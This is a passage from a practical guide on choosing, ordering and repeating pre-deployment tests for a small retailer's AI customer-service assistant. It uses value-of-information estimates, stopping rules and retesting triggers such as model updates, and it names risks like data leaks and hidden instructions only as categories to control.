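Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend information value for checks like this because it expresses the value of removing a particular uncertainty in money, while other measures only rank the inputs. For the retailer, knowing for certain whether the assistant leaks data would be worth $10,800. Certainty would be worth only $350 for offensive content and $200 for refunds. Both amounts are less than either test costs, so the owner can reject both tests without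 estimating their sensitivity.

### The same triage without formulas

An owner who doesn't want to fill in a spreadsheet can ask three questions about each risk.

1. Would any result change what we do?
2. Is the answer in doubt?
3. Is the test cheap compared with the mistake it could prevent?

If all three answers are yes, the risk is worth testing. Otherwise, the owner uses current knowledge to decide whether to control the risk now or launch and monitor it.

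| Risk | Would a result change anything? | Is the answer in doubt? | Is the test cheap? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds outside policy | No, the $2,000 rules are worth having anyway | | | Control now |
| Hidden instructions | No, a fraudster may find a wording the test missed | | | Control now |
| Wrong answers | Yes, a clean result would save the $8,000 control | Yes | Yes, $1,000 against $8,000 | Test |
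| Data leaks | Yes, a clean result would save the $12,000 control | Yes | Yes, $1,500 against $12,000 | Test |
| Unequal treatment | Yes, a failure would start the reviews | Yes | Yes, $500 against $21,000 | Test |
| Offensive content | Yes, a failure would justify a filter | No, nobody thinks it likely enough to buy one | | Launch and monitor |

The second question is about whether to buy the control, so even an unlikely flaw can leave the answer in doubt. A 10% chance of losing $200,000 makes a $12,000 control a close call, while a 5% chance of losing $10,000 clearly doesn't justify a $3,000 filter. In the third question, the mistake is either paying for a control the shop doesn't need or going without one it needs. For unequal treatment, going without the control would cost $30,000 in losses and save $9,000, so the mistake would cost a net $21,000.

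Researchers in other fields use similar shortcuts. In *A simplified method for value of information using constructed scales*, Runge, Rushing and colleagues (2023) scored each uncertainty by its relevance to the decision and its size, then used the scores to choose research on migratory birds. Their scales have a true zero and equal steps, so the scores can validly be multiplied. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* also considers the size of an uncertainty and its effect on the result, and accepts approximate expert judgement on an ordinal scale. Neither approach, as described, includes the cost of finding out, so the retailer needs the third question.

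The questions give the same plan as the formula here, but they work less well for close calls. If the chance of a data leak were 20%, a clean result from this test would lower it only to about 7%, and the owner should still keep the control. People judging by feel would probably pay for the test because they would expect a clean result to reassure them. When a large sum depends on the first answer, the calculation is worth doing for that row.

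### The order of work

The default while a test is running determines what has to happen before launch. Without a test, the owner would buy the controls for wrong answers and data leaks, so the retailer can launch with those controls in place and remove them later. For unequal treatment, the default is no control, and customers would bear the losses while the test runs, so that test should come first.

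1. Install the refund rules and the email check, then send a few requests and emails that they should stop.
2. Update the table. Checking emails also blocks some attempts to extract customers' data, so the chance of a leak may be lower than before.
3. For each remaining test, write down the passing mark and what the shop will do after each result.
4. Test for unequal treatment, which takes about 12 hours, and start the reviews if the assistant fails.
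5. Launch to 10% of customers, with employees handling policy questions and reading replies that contain personal details.
6. Test for wrong answers and data leaks, and remove each control if its test comes back clean.
7. Expand the launch in stages while an employee reads a sample of real conversations.

The two remaining tests take about 63 hours. At full volume, the two temporary controls cost about $385 a week and the assistant saves $1,500 a week, so launching with the controls is cheaper than waiting. An employee who has time before a larger release can look for faults to fix, using the simple adaptive rule that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested on airline scenarios.

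Expected values are a poor guide if a $200,000 leak would close the shop. The owner might then keep the employee reading replies even after a clean test, since about a 3% chance of a flaw would remain. In that case, the test is worth nothing, and the owner can spend the $1,500 on something else.

### When to stop testing

When a flaw is either present or absent, the owner can decide after one confirmed failure. After each clean result, the owner updates the chance of a flaw and applies the same formula again, buying another test only if its EVSI is higher than its cost.

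If the flaws are independent, there is a 62% chance that all three tests come back clean. Even if they do, there is a 19% chance that they missed at least one flaw. More tests can reduce that chance, but each one helps less than the one before.

| Risk | Cost of each test | EVSI of a second test after one clean result | EVSI of a third after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | $1,000 | $2,650 | $570 |
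| Data leaks | $1,500 | $4,250 | $1,300 |
| Unequal treatment | $500 | $1,150 | $480 |

If the owner found more money, a second test for each of these risks would be worth buying, but a third wouldn't. But the table's figures hold only if the second test's misses are independent of the first's, which requires new questions, preferably written by a different person. If nobody can write a sufficiently different test, the owner should stop after the first.

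### A reserve for failures nobody listed

The table covers only the failures the team thought of. Both antibiotic teams left out missed doses, and a shop's first list will probably have similar gaps.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rule for deciding when to stop testing. After each session with an AI system, the tester records whether a new kind of failure appeared. An algorithm then updates an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal another. The tester can check this limit after every session and stop once it falls below a chosen level, and the limit still holds with, say, 95% confidence. Ordinary confidence limits lose their guarantee if the tester checks repeatedly and stops when the result looks good.

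They tried the rule on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Bringing the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Reading that many conversations at three minutes each would cost the retailer $6,090, twice its testing budget. In another version, a language model labels most of the sessions and people check a sample. This version needed only 896 human labels, which would cost about $1,790, but it used 8,943 sessions. It could suit a shop after launch, when about 12 weeks of ordinary business would supply the conversations, but any failures would then affect real customers. A shop assistant probably has fewer ways to fail than a coding agent, so it would probably need fewer sessions.

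Li and colleagues let the developer decide what counts as a new failure. One of their suggestions works well for a shop, which is to count a failure as new only if the existing safeguards wouldn't prevent it. A late refund that the payment software would block is not new, however unusual the customer's story. They acknowledge that the method ignores severity, so it counts an awkward joke and a ruinous leak equally. The shop still needs spending limits and restricted permissions for failures too rare to appear in any sample.

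For a rough estimate, the retailer can use a formula that dates back to work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

Chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / conversations read

Suppose an employee reads 300 conversations from the first stage of the launch and finds five kinds of failure, three of which appear only once. The estimate is 3 / 300 = 1%, or roughly 400 conversations a year if that rate holds all year. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate can vary a lot in small samples and could make someone stop too early. With only three such failures, the true figure could easily be half or double that.

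Reading 300 conversations costs $600, a sensible size for the first reserve. If the owner took it out of the $3,000 before testing, they would have to drop the test for wrong answers and lose $3,080 of EVSI. But they will probably have the money soon after testing, because there is a 98% chance that at least one of the tests for wrong answers and data leaks comes back clean, which would free at least $8,000 a year. The owner can set aside the first $600 of that, and renew the reserve for as long as reading conversations keeps turning up new kinds of failure. Each new kind gets its own row in the table and goes through the same three questions.

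### When to test again

A test result applies to the assistant as it was on the day of the test. IMDA lists three occasions for retesting: scheduled reviews, user feedback about something the tests didn't cover, and significant changes to the application, such as a new model, new instructions or new features.

*AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and recommends treating the move to a new model as a release in its own right. Customers usually get some notice. OpenAI says it always emails affected customers, and on June 2, 2026, it announced that one of its image models would shut down on December 1. Six months gives a shop plenty of time to rerun its tests.

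A newer model can be better overall and still fail at something the old one did correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) looked for such failures in models that judge search results. With one set of instructions, only 2.3% of cases got worse between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Instructions that made the model follow a rigid series of steps led to much higher failure rates of this kind in nearly every model family. A retailer that uses a model to mark its tests faces this risk twice, because an update to the assistant can introduce new failures, and an update to the judge can change the scores even if the assistant stays the same.

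A model's behavior can change without notice. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no change visible to customers. In their own small trial, a database function written by the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but it could have been chance, because they ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times and identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Their advice, which doesn't depend on that result, is for the deployer to set a minimum standard for each risk category, test the categories separately, and review any update that falls below a standard before adopting it.

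The retailer can reuse its scripts as a retest set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small, fixed set that covers the main tasks and every failure seen so far. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds two cheap precautions. The retailer can ask the provider for a fixed model version, if one is available, and keep a few canary cases, which are test conversations that quickly show when a model's behaviour has changed.

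| Trigger | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model, new instructions or new tools | All the scripts, plus the checks that the controls work |
| New returns policy | The scripts on policy answers, after correcting the expected answers |
| New version of the judge model | Answers that a person has already marked, to see whether the judge still agrees |
| A failure of a new kind | That case and several variations, which then join the set |
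| New powers for the assistant, such as issuing vouchers | The triage itself, starting with a new row |
| A month with no known change | 20 canary conversations |

Retesting costs much less than the first test because the scripts and marking rules already exist. At the highest model fee quoted earlier, running 100 conversations costs $360. If a new model arrives halfway through the year and the owner again estimates a 30% chance of serious wrong answers, a retest is worth about $1,540 over the remaining six months. Each monthly canary run costs at most $72 and has a 64% chance of catching a flaw that shows up in 5% of conversations, so a month without failures is only weak evidence that no such flaw exists.

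Hard cases make good canaries because they expose more failures, but they also greatly overstate the failure rate. Asgari and colleagues compared ways of picking a fifth of the tasks in ten public tests of AI agents. On a test of 500 coding tasks, a typical agent failed 53 of the 100 that a language model rated hardest, compared with 27 of 100 random tasks. Small samples also estimate the failure rate badly. The closest match to a shop was a test of 50 airline customer-service tasks. Estimates of the success rate based on 10 of those tasks, picked by category, were typically off by 13 percentage points, slightly worse than estimates from 10 picked at random. The retailer should therefore rerun the whole set to find out how often the assistant fails.

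### Where FMEA still helps, and when to skip the calculation

The owner would have struggled to fill in the table without the first half of an FMEA, because the process map supplies the list of failures and shows where a control could go. The owner can keep the map, the list and the controls, and replace the three ratings with a probability, a loss in dollars and the cost of a control.

Estimating those numbers also takes time. If three people spend half an hour on each of the six categories, filling in the table takes nine hours of work and costs $360. That is reasonable before spending $3,000 on tests, but not before spending $500. The same three people might answer the three questions about all six risks in half an hour, which would cost $60. Larger organisations have the same problem. *Rapid Value of Information Using Minimal Modelling*, by Rothery, Glynn and Koffijberg, offers a quicker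 estimate for research funders who work to fixed deadlines and can't build full models.

Some rows don't need a calculation at any budget. If a control takes an hour to set up, like the daily cap on refunds, the owner should install it. If a law or a contract requires a test, its EVSI doesn't matter. And if nobody can say whether a loss would be $5,000 or $500,000, the formula can justify almost any decision, so the owner should first look through the accounts or limit what the assistant can do.
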